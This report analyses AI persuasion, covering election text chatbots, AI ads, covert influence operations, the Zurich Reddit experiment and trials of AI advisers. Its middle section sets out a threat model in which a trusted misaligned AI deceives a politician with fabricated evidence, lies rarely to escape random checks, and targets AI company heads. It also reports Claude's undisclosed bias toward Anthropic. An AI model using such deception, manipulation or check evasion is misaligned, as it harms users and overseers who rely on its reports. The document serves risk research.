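A political campaign usually has no popular AI assistant of its own, so it has to persuade people to start a conversation. In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns tried to do this by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but decided to let chatbots text voters for him. A campaign gives such a chatbot approved material and instructions for engaging people. The chatbot can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

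Few voters reply to campaign messages. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded. The group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor, a candidate in a Wisconsin election, and told Wisconsin Public Radio that just over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells this service, says that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But his firm had sent 2.5 million messages that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. Both rates could be true if the firm texted each voter several times.

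Suppose that a campaign texts one million voters. The reply rate of 1.7% comes from a real campaign, while the share of repliers who change their vote, 4 in 100, is an assumption:

*1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.04 = 680 votes*

The next table shows how many votes would change under other assumptions. Two in 100 is close to the rise in support for Kamala Harris among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris model of Lin and colleagues. The figure of 21 in 100 is the overt effect in the UBI experiment and is almost certainly too high for a national election.

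| Share of voters who reply | 2 in 100 change their vote | 4 in 100 | 21 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (Wisconsin) | 180 | 360 | 1,890 |
| 1.7% (the campaign Tadepalli cites) | 340 | 680 | 3,570 |
| 10% (top of the vendor's range) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 21,000 |

The figure of 680 may be too high. Some replies are presumably requests to stop texting, and a voter who sends one message has not had the kind of conversation that researchers study. If only people who exchange ten or more texts can be persuaded, and they are 10% to 20% of those who reply, the figure falls to between 68 and 136. That many votes can decide a close local race but hardly ever decide a national one.

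*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) has as its main point that the reply rate matters as much as the chatbot's persuasiveness. Doubling the reply rate from 1.7% to 3.4% would win as many extra votes as making the chatbot twice as persuasive. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, considers persuading people the easy part and getting their attention the hard part.

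### The cost of a persuaded voter

Replies may be rare but still worth buying if each text is cheap enough. Simon reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen's team, from the framework for assessing persuasion risks, that persuasion by a language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. The comparable figure for traditional campaign methods is $100. The estimate treats persuasion as two steps, since a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments supply the rate of acceptance, and the costs of reaching people in real campaigns supply the rest. In its simplest form, the calculation is

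*cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one voter into a conversation ÷ share of those voters who are persuaded*

If 4 in 100 people change their minds, $48 to $75 per persuaded voter works out to roughly $2 to $3 per conversation. The computing for a chat costs far less than that, so nearly all the money goes on finding someone willing to talk, and falling prices for AI models would barely change the estimate. A more persuasive model would change it more, since doubling the share of people persuaded would halve the cost per persuaded voter. In more recent experiments, Chen and colleagues found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, whereas earlier research had found no clear advantage.

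Priced the same way, a million texts at an assumed 4 cents each cost $40,000, or about $59 for each of the 680 votes, which would be a bargain for most campaigns. But a campaign that wanted 100,000 votes at this rate would have to text about 147 million people. It would run out of voters to text long before it ran out of money, and people would probably become less willing to reply as they received more of these texts. Traditional methods cost more per vote in this estimate, but a campaign can use them on a far larger scale because an advertisement does not need a reply.

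A low cost per vote therefore matters most where only a few votes are needed. It could help a city council candidate who cannot afford television ads, or a small advocacy group with a well-chosen list of phone numbers, but it would not by itself let anyone sway a national electorate.

### AI advertisements and the polls

Most of the money that campaigns spent on AI in the midterms went on advertisements. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had counted at least 164 political advertisements made or altered with AI, with total spending of just under $80 million. The project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found them through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own checks for AI visuals. It said the count was too low, because all three methods would miss an advertisement with no label and no obvious signs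 of AI.

Political campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements by the end of the 2026 midterms, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which summarizes a report by the journalism institute Poynter. That was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 election cycle. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the advertisements.

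The Republicans then lost badly. Javaid (2026) mentions in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the Democrat James Talarico won the Texas Senate race despite being one of the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes, AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, there should have been a late swing towards the party that used them most, and the polls would have missed part of it. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

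The argument counts somewhat against the idea that AI advertising gave Republicans a hidden advantage of several points. It is weak evidence about smaller effects, and a stronger opposing influence could have hidden even a large one. Polls miss for many reasons, such as wrong guesses about who will vote and differences between people who answer pollsters and people who don't. Persuasion before the last polls would also show up in those polls, so it would not cause them to miss.

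Other spending complicates the comparison too. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), total advertising for the election had passed $7 billion by 29 October, so the identified AI advertisements made up less than 3% of it. In the two weeks before 25 October, 93% of the spending on Georgia's Senate race and 84% in North Carolina favoured the Democrats. In Texas, about two thirds favoured the Republicans, but Talarico still won. The Republican defeat there is no stronger evidence against AI advertisements than against ordinary ones, on which Republicans spent far more.

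The small size of the effect is a bigger problem for the argument. In the text campaign above, 680 votes changed among a million voters, or about 0.07%. If all 680 switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would move by about 0.14 points. A polling error of four points is almost thirty times that, so polls could not reveal whether such a campaign had worked.

AI-generated advertisements are also a poor test of what the experiments measured. AI makes a video cheaper to produce, but viewers still cannot answer it or ask it questions, and their opinion of AI may hurt the sponsor. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 survey in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. At least 29 states had restricted or banned AI in campaign advertisements. The reply rate to campaign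 texts is better evidence for Tadepalli's conclusion because it directly measures the step that the experiments leave out.

### Covert operators and their audiences

Foreign influence operations are a harder test because the people who run them want results and have few scruples. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations that used its products. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

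OpenAI's account from October 2026 is less one-sided. A Russian operation used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks, and worked through a front organisation in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. Some of its claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed or spread nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, but its social media comments attracted little notice. In both cases, the operators did best when they used outlets or institutions that already had readers or some credibility, and got very little from new accounts with no followers, even when the writing was good.

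An official denial is evidence that a claim reached people, but not that they believed it. OpenAI can describe only the operations it has caught. A skilful operation might look like ordinary users with ordinary opinions, or run on a downloadable model that no company monitors. Tadepalli doubts that anyone has ever changed their mind because of an anonymous account that posts obvious AI prose. He is probably right about accounts that people recognise as bots. But people cannot report being persuaded by a bot they took for a person, so a lack of such reports is weak evidence about bots that pass for people.

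A covert experiment on Reddit provides some evidence about whether experimental effects carry over to whole populations. Researchers from the University of Zurich used GPT-4o to write comments under several accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without telling users that they were debating with an AI. The team's paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), cites experts' warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. The researchers halted the work after a backlash over its ethics, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026).

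Linch reports that the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing people's minds. In an earlier test by OpenAI, paid raters compared GPT-4o's arguments with human ones from the same forum and placed GPT-4o's at about the 78th percentile. The live accounts also lied about who was speaking, an advantage that most laboratory studies do not allow. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

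Linch argues that this makes the test more realistic, because people who use AI persuasion to seize power or cause serious harm will not ask an ethics committee for permission. Experiments with honest AI may therefore underestimate how persuasive their AI could be, which is a good reason not to treat laboratory effects as an upper limit. False identities might also help AI reach more people, since someone who would ignore a stranger's argument may reply to a person who claims to share their suffering.

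But the forum is unusual because its users ask for counterarguments and publicly credit the comments that change their minds, so the AI never had to win their attention. The ranking also compares the AI with other commenters, many of whom may have put little effort into their replies, and the study had no control group to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. The influence operations that OpenAI exposed were also free to lie, yet most struggled to find an audience. Ignoring ethical limits probably helps a persuader more within a conversation than in reaching more people.

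### Whether attention is a separate problem

Tadepalli, Simon and Linch all see a gap between experiments and the real world, but they draw different conclusions. Tadepalli thinks experiments test an easy version of the task, in which people volunteer their time, hold their views loosely and trust the AI by default. Simon expects several bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including the difficulty of changing opinions people have already formed. Linch gives more weight to the scarcity of real-world effects than to the experiments.

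Some of these explanations fit the evidence better than others. In the contest with expert humans, AI's lead was larger among people who started out opposed. This counts against the explanation that people in experiments were persuadable mainly because they held their views loosely, since AI should then do badly with opponents. In the UBI experiment, the stealth and overt groups came from the same pool of volunteers, so the kind of people who volunteer cannot explain the difference between 0.034 and 0.36. The missing conversation and the short message explain it better.

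The disagreement with Linch is partly about how to define persuasion. Linch's broad definition includes capturing attention, so an AI that nobody answers is a poor persuader however well it argues. On the narrower definition that most researchers use, the same AI is a very good persuader with a small audience. The choice of definition matters for predictions. If capturing attention is a skill, AI systems may get better at it, for example by learning which opening messages get replies. If attention is a fixed supply that everyone competes for, rival campaigns will copy an opening that works and it will then stop working, as happened with many forms of advertising. Both views are probably partly true, but the reply rates from 2026 come from the first years of the technology and are not a safe guide to its limit.

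### Who controls the channel

A company with a popular assistant does not have to buy attention. Suppose that 100 million voters use the same assistant, and that a slant in its answers moves 1 in 100 of them to vote differently:

*100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000 votes*

Both numbers are assumptions. One percentage point is also the best estimate for stealth persuasion in the UBI experiment, but the interval around it includes zero, and Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election. Under these assumptions, the assistant wins about 1,470 times as many votes as the text chatbot, even though its effect on each person it talks to is only a quarter as large. A text campaign with the earlier reply rate would have to contact almost 1.5 billion voters to match it, several times the population of the United States.

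Some users raise politics themselves, so the assistant doesn't have to slip arguments into conversations about something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* cites figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such request, from a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop a Republican candidate for mayor from reaching the second round. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

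These shares are small, but the number of conversations is very large. If 100 million voters each had ten conversations a week, 0.51% would be about five million conversations on elections every week, and 0.01% would be about 100,000 requests for advice on how to vote. People who ask such questions want an answer and will read more than a sentence of it, so these conversations are much more like a survey experiment than the stealth treatment. If the five million conversations were all with different people and 4 in 100 changed their vote, slanting only those conversations would change about 200,000 votes in a week. That estimate is high, because many of the conversations would be about polling hours, and people who raise politics tend to hold firmer views.

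The conclusion of Velez and colleagues therefore applies better to slipping arguments into unrelated chats than to slanting answers to political questions. In both cases, the power belongs to whoever can change what the assistant tells people, which means primarily the company, but also an employee with access to the assistant's instructions or a government that can put pressure on the company. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. A change in tone when people ask about a candidate would be harder for any one user to spot.

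However, outsiders can look for it. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that ask a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. This is easier than monitoring millions of private text messages, because all the answers come from one company's chatbot. Audits work less well if the chatbot answers people differently depending on what it knows about them, since an auditor's new account has no history.

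Campaigns are also trying to influence the assistants' answers from outside. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised candidates to state their positions clearly online and to write pages that start with a voter's problem, as voters' questions to chatbots do. The study also found that chatbots frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. Candidates who follow this advice might reach more voters than they would by text message, and those voters would not know that a campaign had shaped the answer. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they used, but their experiment did not test this.

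A misaligned AI that already ran a popular assistant would have an audience without paying for it and without anyone deciding to use the assistant for persuasion. If it needed to influence only a few engineers or officials, a low average effect across a population would not show that those people were hard to influence.

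## How trusted assistants and advisers could gain influence

Simon considers getting people's attention the hard part of persuasion, but an AI that people already consult has their attention. An official who asks an assistant to summarise a bill will read the answer, and will probably rely on it if the last fifty summaries were good. The early 2026 blog post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such trust would let an AI mislead its users even if it were not especially good at arguing.

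### The politician and the adviser

The author has in mind systems far more capable than today's, which outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and make AI research a hundred times faster. Such an AI is trying to make people believe certain falsehoods. It may seek power for itself, or a foreign state may have tampered with its training to give it a secret loyalty, in which case the goal comes from people. Either way, the argument has roughly these steps:

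1. The AI gives good advice for a long time, and people who follow it do better than people who don't.
2. Its users check less and less of what it tells them. Those who go on checking everything work more slowly and fall behind.
3. The AI also selects what its users see, because it summarises their documents, sorts their messages and looks up evidence for them.
4. Their colleagues consult the same AI, so a second opinion often comes from the same source as the first.
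5. Occasionally the AI makes a false claim, which looks just like its many surprising but true ones.

In one hypothetical example, an AI wants to turn a busy politician against a longtime adviser. The politician once dismissed the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. The state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician's approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping to limit the damage. So the politician listens when the AI reports that the adviser is secretly undermining the politician.

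Over the next month, the politician sees more evidence against the adviser. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work lately. A think tank publishes graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently wrong, but the AI fabricated them. Emails, some of them fake, come in from constituents demanding action on the issue that the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's favour, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

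A politician could reason well and still be fooled here. Suppose the odds that the adviser is disloyal start at 1 to 50, and each of the four reports (the AI's warning, the chief of staff's remark, the think tank's graphs and the emails) is three times as likely to appear if the adviser is disloyal. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which makes disloyalty 62% likely. If all four come from the same AI, they are worth no more than one report, and disloyalty is only 6% likely.

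It also helps the AI to lie rarely. If users check a share *c* of its claims against a source it has not influenced, and they check at random, then

*chance that k lies all escape = (1 − c)ᵏ*

If users check 5% of an AI's claims, they have a 5% chance of catching any one lie but a 90% chance of catching at least one of 45.

However, people are more likely to check what they are told before a serious decision, such as dismissing a trusted colleague, and the politician could simply ask the adviser for an explanation. The author expects the adviser's protests to fail often, because they are one argument against many, and compares this to tobacco executives who long maintained that smoking was safe. But the executives made money from their false belief, whereas the politician would lose a loyal adviser. The scenario is more plausible for decisions that seem too minor to discuss.

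Something similar has already happened by accident. A reader of the post pointed to a British case in which police banned Israeli football fans from a match, citing evidence that an AI had made up, including a previous visit by the team. The error was later discovered, and the local police chief stepped down.

### How far trust would go

One critic of the post compares AI to the technical experts who already advise politicians. Many of these experts exaggerate the threats in their field or have political biases. They have a good deal of influence, but democracies have survived them. The author replies that each human adviser reaches few decision-makers, and that politicians have so far mostly judged for themselves whether an adviser is right and what the adviser stands to gain. An AI would be both an adviser and an executive assistant, so it would also summarise the documents that might contradict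 it.

The critic accepts that leaders would be tempted to defer to a sufficiently capable AI on every question of strategy, but calls this deference rather than persuasion. It is both under the definition most researchers use. The distinction still matters for choosing remedies, because a source of advice independent of the AI would do far more about misplaced trust than making the AI worse at arguing.

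People also resist claims that go against their interests. One reply is that the incentive to trust a useful adviser depends little on any particular claim. The AI can also frame a claim to suit the listener's interests, for example by telling an official that a decision will help with re-election. Mercier expects listeners to judge a speaker's competence and interests, but a long record of good advice is strong evidence only of competence, because an adviser with a hidden goal would also give good advice until that goal was at stake.

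Developers might notice a falsehood and train the AI not to repeat it. The critic expects them to control what their models say about the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned or conscious. The author is less sure that they would succeed if the AI was already hard to steer. Whether developers notice a false claim depends largely on how often the AI repeats it. The research group Truthful AI found that when users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment, Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic, their developer, than if it was in OpenAI. The models mostly did not disclose this influence. The researchers could detect the slant by asking the same question many times with only the company's name changed. Nobody can do that with a single claim about one politician's adviser, which people outside the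 office would not recognise as false.

The author suggests several precautions but doubts that any is sufficient. Governments could avoid giving all copies of an AI one large shared memory, which would make it harder for the copies to coordinate a story. Outside researchers could test models for lying and publicise what they find. A rival AI might also expose a lie, if it had the motive and the opportunity.

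### Winning over a few powerful people

An AI adviser could gain influence through a few powerful clients. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the most obvious first targets. These companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk with close to a billion people, so control of one such company could be worth more to an AI than the support of millions of voters. The paper also predicts that these executives would be unusually easy to win over, since they tend to expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they helped create. This prediction is speculative, and the executives also employ people whose job is to find out how the models misbehave.

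The author's friend objected that societies push back, with so many people competing for power that few easy routes to it stay open for long. The author answers that this competition has failed to close off such routes in times of crisis. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait too. It could also back many people at once and concentrate on those who make progress.

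Backing many people increases the risk of exposure, which the author does not account for. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI backs 50 people, each with a 2% chance of gaining the power it wants and a 5% chance of exposing the AI, all independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, but the chance that at least one exposes the AI is 92%. Since all 50 have the same backer, one exposure could end the whole effort. The strategy looks good only if exposure is much rarer than success.

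Rivals are a serious obstacle to anyone who openly seeks to rule. Opponents, courts and journalists gain from exposing a leader's bad decisions, whether or not they know an AI was behind them. But they can react only to what they notice, and they would probably miss a postponed audit or a slightly worse appointment. One commenter asks what an AI that still needed people to run the economy would do with its influence. Another answers that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once the robots could do the work. Many executives and governments would gladly grant most of what this plan requires anyway, which makes it more plausible than a plan to install a dictator.

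### Following advice without noticing

Experiments support parts of the adviser argument. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial with 50 analysts trained in working out causes from data. The analysts spent about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices of method, such as whether to give every farm equal weight, and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent was told to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

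On the four choices of method, the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of them would have picked it anyway. If the agent settled a share *d* of the choices, and the remaining ones matched the coin flip half the time, then

*d + (1 − d) ÷ 2 = 0.86, so d = 0.72*

The agent's random preference determined about 72% of the choices, assuming nobody deliberately went against it. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that analysts who had already taken the other side switched in 60% of cases. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance.

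Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not a mistake. The analysts also had good reason to value its help. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses had serious flaws without AI, compared with 6% with it. By the same account, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected people from the agent's influence. The analysts knew statistics but not farming, as Wright points out, and they had nothing to lose if the cooperative chose badly. Still, they deferred to the agent on most choices and rarely mentioned it afterwards, and the adviser argument depends on both behaviours. Herdağdelen and colleagues also warn that if many experts use one model, its preferences could look like a consensus among them.

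Even before chatbots, professionals could be unaware of what influenced their judgments. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the students admitted the influence and the agents largely denied it. The site also describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it.

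Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how people respond to bad advice from an AI. Their 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. For each decision, they rated four options before and after talking to an AI adviser, and one option was best for the situation described. One group had a neutral adviser. A second group's adviser had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, such as a product that locks buyers into a subscription. A third group's adviser had the same hidden aim and was also given a set of established influence tactics.

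Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives the results of the experiment, which appeared in a scientific journal in September 2026. The misleading advisers made the odds that people would prefer a worse option about five to eight times as high. The share who preferred one rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one. The decisions were imaginary, so a bad choice had no real consequences. But the advisers also had no record of good advice, which suggests that many people trust an AI adviser before it has shown that its advice is good.

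### Four weeks with a friendly AI

People may also rely on an assistant because they like it. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, 2,028 British adults talked with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer ones joked, expressed emotions and showed an interest in the relationship, while the colder ones behaved more like tools. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

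The table shows differences in points on 100-point scales, averaged over the study or measured at its end.

| Measure | Warm instead of cold AI | Personal topics instead of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Willingness to share personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Rating it as helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
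| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Reliance here means acting on the AI's advice, using its information or wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. A warm manner increased reliance only slightly. The topic had about three times as much effect, with personal conversations producing more reliance than political ones. That difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Hearing about someone's problems would apparently do more than a warm manner to make an AI their adviser.

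Some participants wanted more of the AI while enjoying it less. The warm versions' lead in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, but people became sadder about conversations ending, especially in the last week. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing this combination, and estimated one extra case for every 23 people who talked with a warm AI instead of a cold one. A month of conversations with a warm AI had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health. The effects on attachment were largest with a moderately warm AI, only a little warmer than the typical model released in 2025.

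*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concludes that research has not shown true psychological attachment to chatbots or a distinct behavioural addiction. But even mild attachment could matter if a developer had to withdraw a misbehaving assistant that its users would miss.

After a month with a warm AI, people also believed more strongly that AI systems are actually conscious, scoring 4.9 points higher than people who had used a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Nobody had instructed the model to argue that AI is conscious, although the warm versions did express emotions and claim to have experiences. Long contact with an AI can evidently change a general belief without any open attempt at persuasion.

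### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

In the most dramatic cases of AI influence, people lose touch with reality during long exchanges with a chatbot that affirms what they say, which is sometimes called "AI psychosis". *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that these cases prove existing AI can get some people to wreck their own lives, and predicts that more typical people will become susceptible as models improve.

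It is hard to tell how common such cases are. The closest large-scale figures come from Anthropic and outside researchers, who looked for signs that Claude was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in 1.5 million conversations. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports signs of distorted beliefs about reality in 1 in 1,300 conversations and of distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. At those rates, 100 million conversations a week would include about 77,000 with signs of distorted beliefs and 17,000 with signs of distorted actions.

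These rates do not measure psychosis, because a conversation can distort someone's view of reality without making them delusional, and one person may account for many such conversations. To find out how many delusions chatbots cause, researchers would have to diagnose people and compare chatbot users with similar people who do not use chatbots, since some users would have become ill anyway. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a paper that links extensive chatbot use to severe outcomes including suicide. That paper has the same problem, because people who are already unwell may talk to chatbots more.

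User feedback is a poor safeguard here. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The AI You Like Most Is the One Taking Over Your Decisions* that people most approved of the conversations that researchers classed as disempowering. Developers who train models on user approval could therefore reward disempowering behaviour, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated users.

These cases are limited evidence about deliberate influence. A chatbot that affirms whatever a user believes is not leading that user towards a goal of its own. The people affected may also have been unusually vulnerable, and an AI that needed to influence a particular engineer or minister could not count on that person being as vulnerable.

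### Testing trust built up over months

None of these four studies tested what happens when an assistant that people have trusted for months misleads them. Sabour and colleagues tested bad advice, but from an unfamiliar adviser. Kirk and colleagues followed people for a month but did not give them misleading advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues ran a single session in which the options were reasonable. The eight-week field experiment slipped in political opinions, not false advice about users' own affairs.

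A direct test could give one group of professionals an accurate assistant for six months and a second group the same assistant for only the final week. The assistant would then give both groups the same false claim, which they could find to be false by checking. About 390 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who accept the claim. If the adviser argument is right, the long-term users would accept it more often. But they might instead have learned where the assistant tends to go wrong, as the quiz takers studied by Liu and colleagues seemed to.

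The researchers could also vary whether colleagues used the same assistant or different ones, to see how much protection a second opinion gives. For ethical reasons, the false claim would have to be harmless, so the test could not show how carefully people check when a colleague's job is at stake.

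## When competing persuaders cancel each other's influence

If every party, company and government had persuasive AI, they would all be arguing against each other, and the content their language models produced for opposing sides could cancel out. Jones and Bergen mention this as one reason why language models might have little effect overall. On a smaller scale, if an official's assistant slants its summary of a bill, a colleague who uses another company's assistant may get a different summary.

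### The argument and its conditions

Competing persuaders might cancel each other's influence because AI spreads quickly. A party whose chatbot wins over voters would soon lose its advantage, since its opponents can buy the same model, or a similar one a few months later. Voters would then hear an excellent case for each side, including the best objections to the other, and settle roughly where their own values and experience would have put them. Both parties would have to keep paying for chatbots to avoid losing ground, but neither would gain any. The same could hold for a misaligned AI if other AI systems with different goals were able and willing to expose it.

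For this to work, the persuaders must want opposite things, reach the same people and be about equally strong. If their effects simply add up, the average shift in opinion across a population is

*net influence = (A's reach × A's effect) − (B's reach × B's effect)*

When two opposing sides become more persuasive by the same factor, the net shift in opinion towards the side with greater reach grows. Suppose each side's message moves the people who take it in towards that side by an average of 4 points out of 100, and A's message reaches 60% of the population while B's reaches only 20%. The net shift towards A is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6 points. If both sides become twice as persuasive, it rises to 3.2 points, although A has gained no skill relative to B.

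| Case | Side A | Side B | Net shift towards A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reach and effect | 40% × 4 | 40% × 4 | 0 |
| A reaches more people | 60% × 4 | 20% × 4 | 1.6 |
| Both sides twice as persuasive | 60% × 8 | 20% × 8 | 3.2 |
| B three times as persuasive as A | 60% × 4 | 20% × 12 | 0 |
| A uses AI, B uses elite debaters | 40% × 13 | 40% × 8 | 2.0 |

The last row uses rounded effects from Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and expert humans. In the row above it, B would have to triple its effect to make up for its lack of reach. That would be hard, since no single change raised a model's effect by much more than half in the 2025 experiments on what makes AI persuasive.

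The formula gives an average and doesn't show who heard which persuader. If A and B reach people independently, 48% of the population hear only A, 8% hear only B, and only the 12% who hear both can weigh one case against the other.

### Evidence from human campaigns

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely hear more messages but also reject more of those that clash with their values. When American leaders broadly agreed on the Vietnam War in the mid-1960s, well-informed people supported it most, whether they were liberal or conservative. After the leaders split, well-informed liberals turned against the war while well-informed conservatives kept supporting it. The opposing messages therefore limited how far overall public opinion moved, but they also divided the best-informed people. In a 1996 essay, Zaller added that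 the media seem to have little influence partly because opposing messages offset each other, and that large effects appear when one side's messages dominate.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing messages in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Their participants read arguments about limits on urban growth or about an extremist group's request to hold a rally. A strong argument heard alone moved opinion, but two strong arguments on opposite sides largely offset each other. When participants read a strong argument and a weak opposing one, their opinions moved toward the strong one, and repeating an argument mattered less than its quality. Competition protected people from being swayed only when both sides made strong arguments. The result also suggests that a campaign gains little by sending more messages to people it has already reached, and much more by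 reaching people who hear no opposing argument.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, including nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people chose in US general elections was zero. Contacting voters long before the election did have an effect when it was measured immediately, but the effect faded.

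When a field experiment finds that contacting voters had no effect on their support, it means that one more contact adds almost nothing when voters already know the candidates' parties and have heard plenty about them. It doesn't show that opposing campaigns cancelled each other's influence. In these experiments, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters and leaves the others alone, while its opponents campaign to both groups. If the opponents' influence merely subtracted from the campaign's own, it would lower support equally in both groups and leave the difference between them unchanged. The result is therefore a reason to expect small effects from AI in general elections too, even if only one side uses it.

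Television advertising tests the formula more directly because researchers can compare the two sides' totals. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied American elections from 2000 to 2018 and found that candidates did better where they aired more advertisements than their opponents. The effect was much larger for lower offices than for the presidency. An advantage in reach seems to matter most where voters know little about the candidates.

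### Experiments with more than one AI

No published experiment seems to have had two opposing AI campaigners try to persuade the same voter. Lin and colleagues tested models for both candidates in the 2024 US election, but each participant talked with only one. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the pro-Harris model moved Trump supporters by almost four points and the pro-Trump model moved Harris supporters by more than two. If each candidate had half the voters and everyone talked to the other side's model, average opinion would move towards Harris by less than one point. The two effects would mostly cancel in the average, but not within any individual voter.

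*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a contest between persuaders over the same person. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued either for or against it. Among 1,092 people, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the model was about equally persuasive on both sides.

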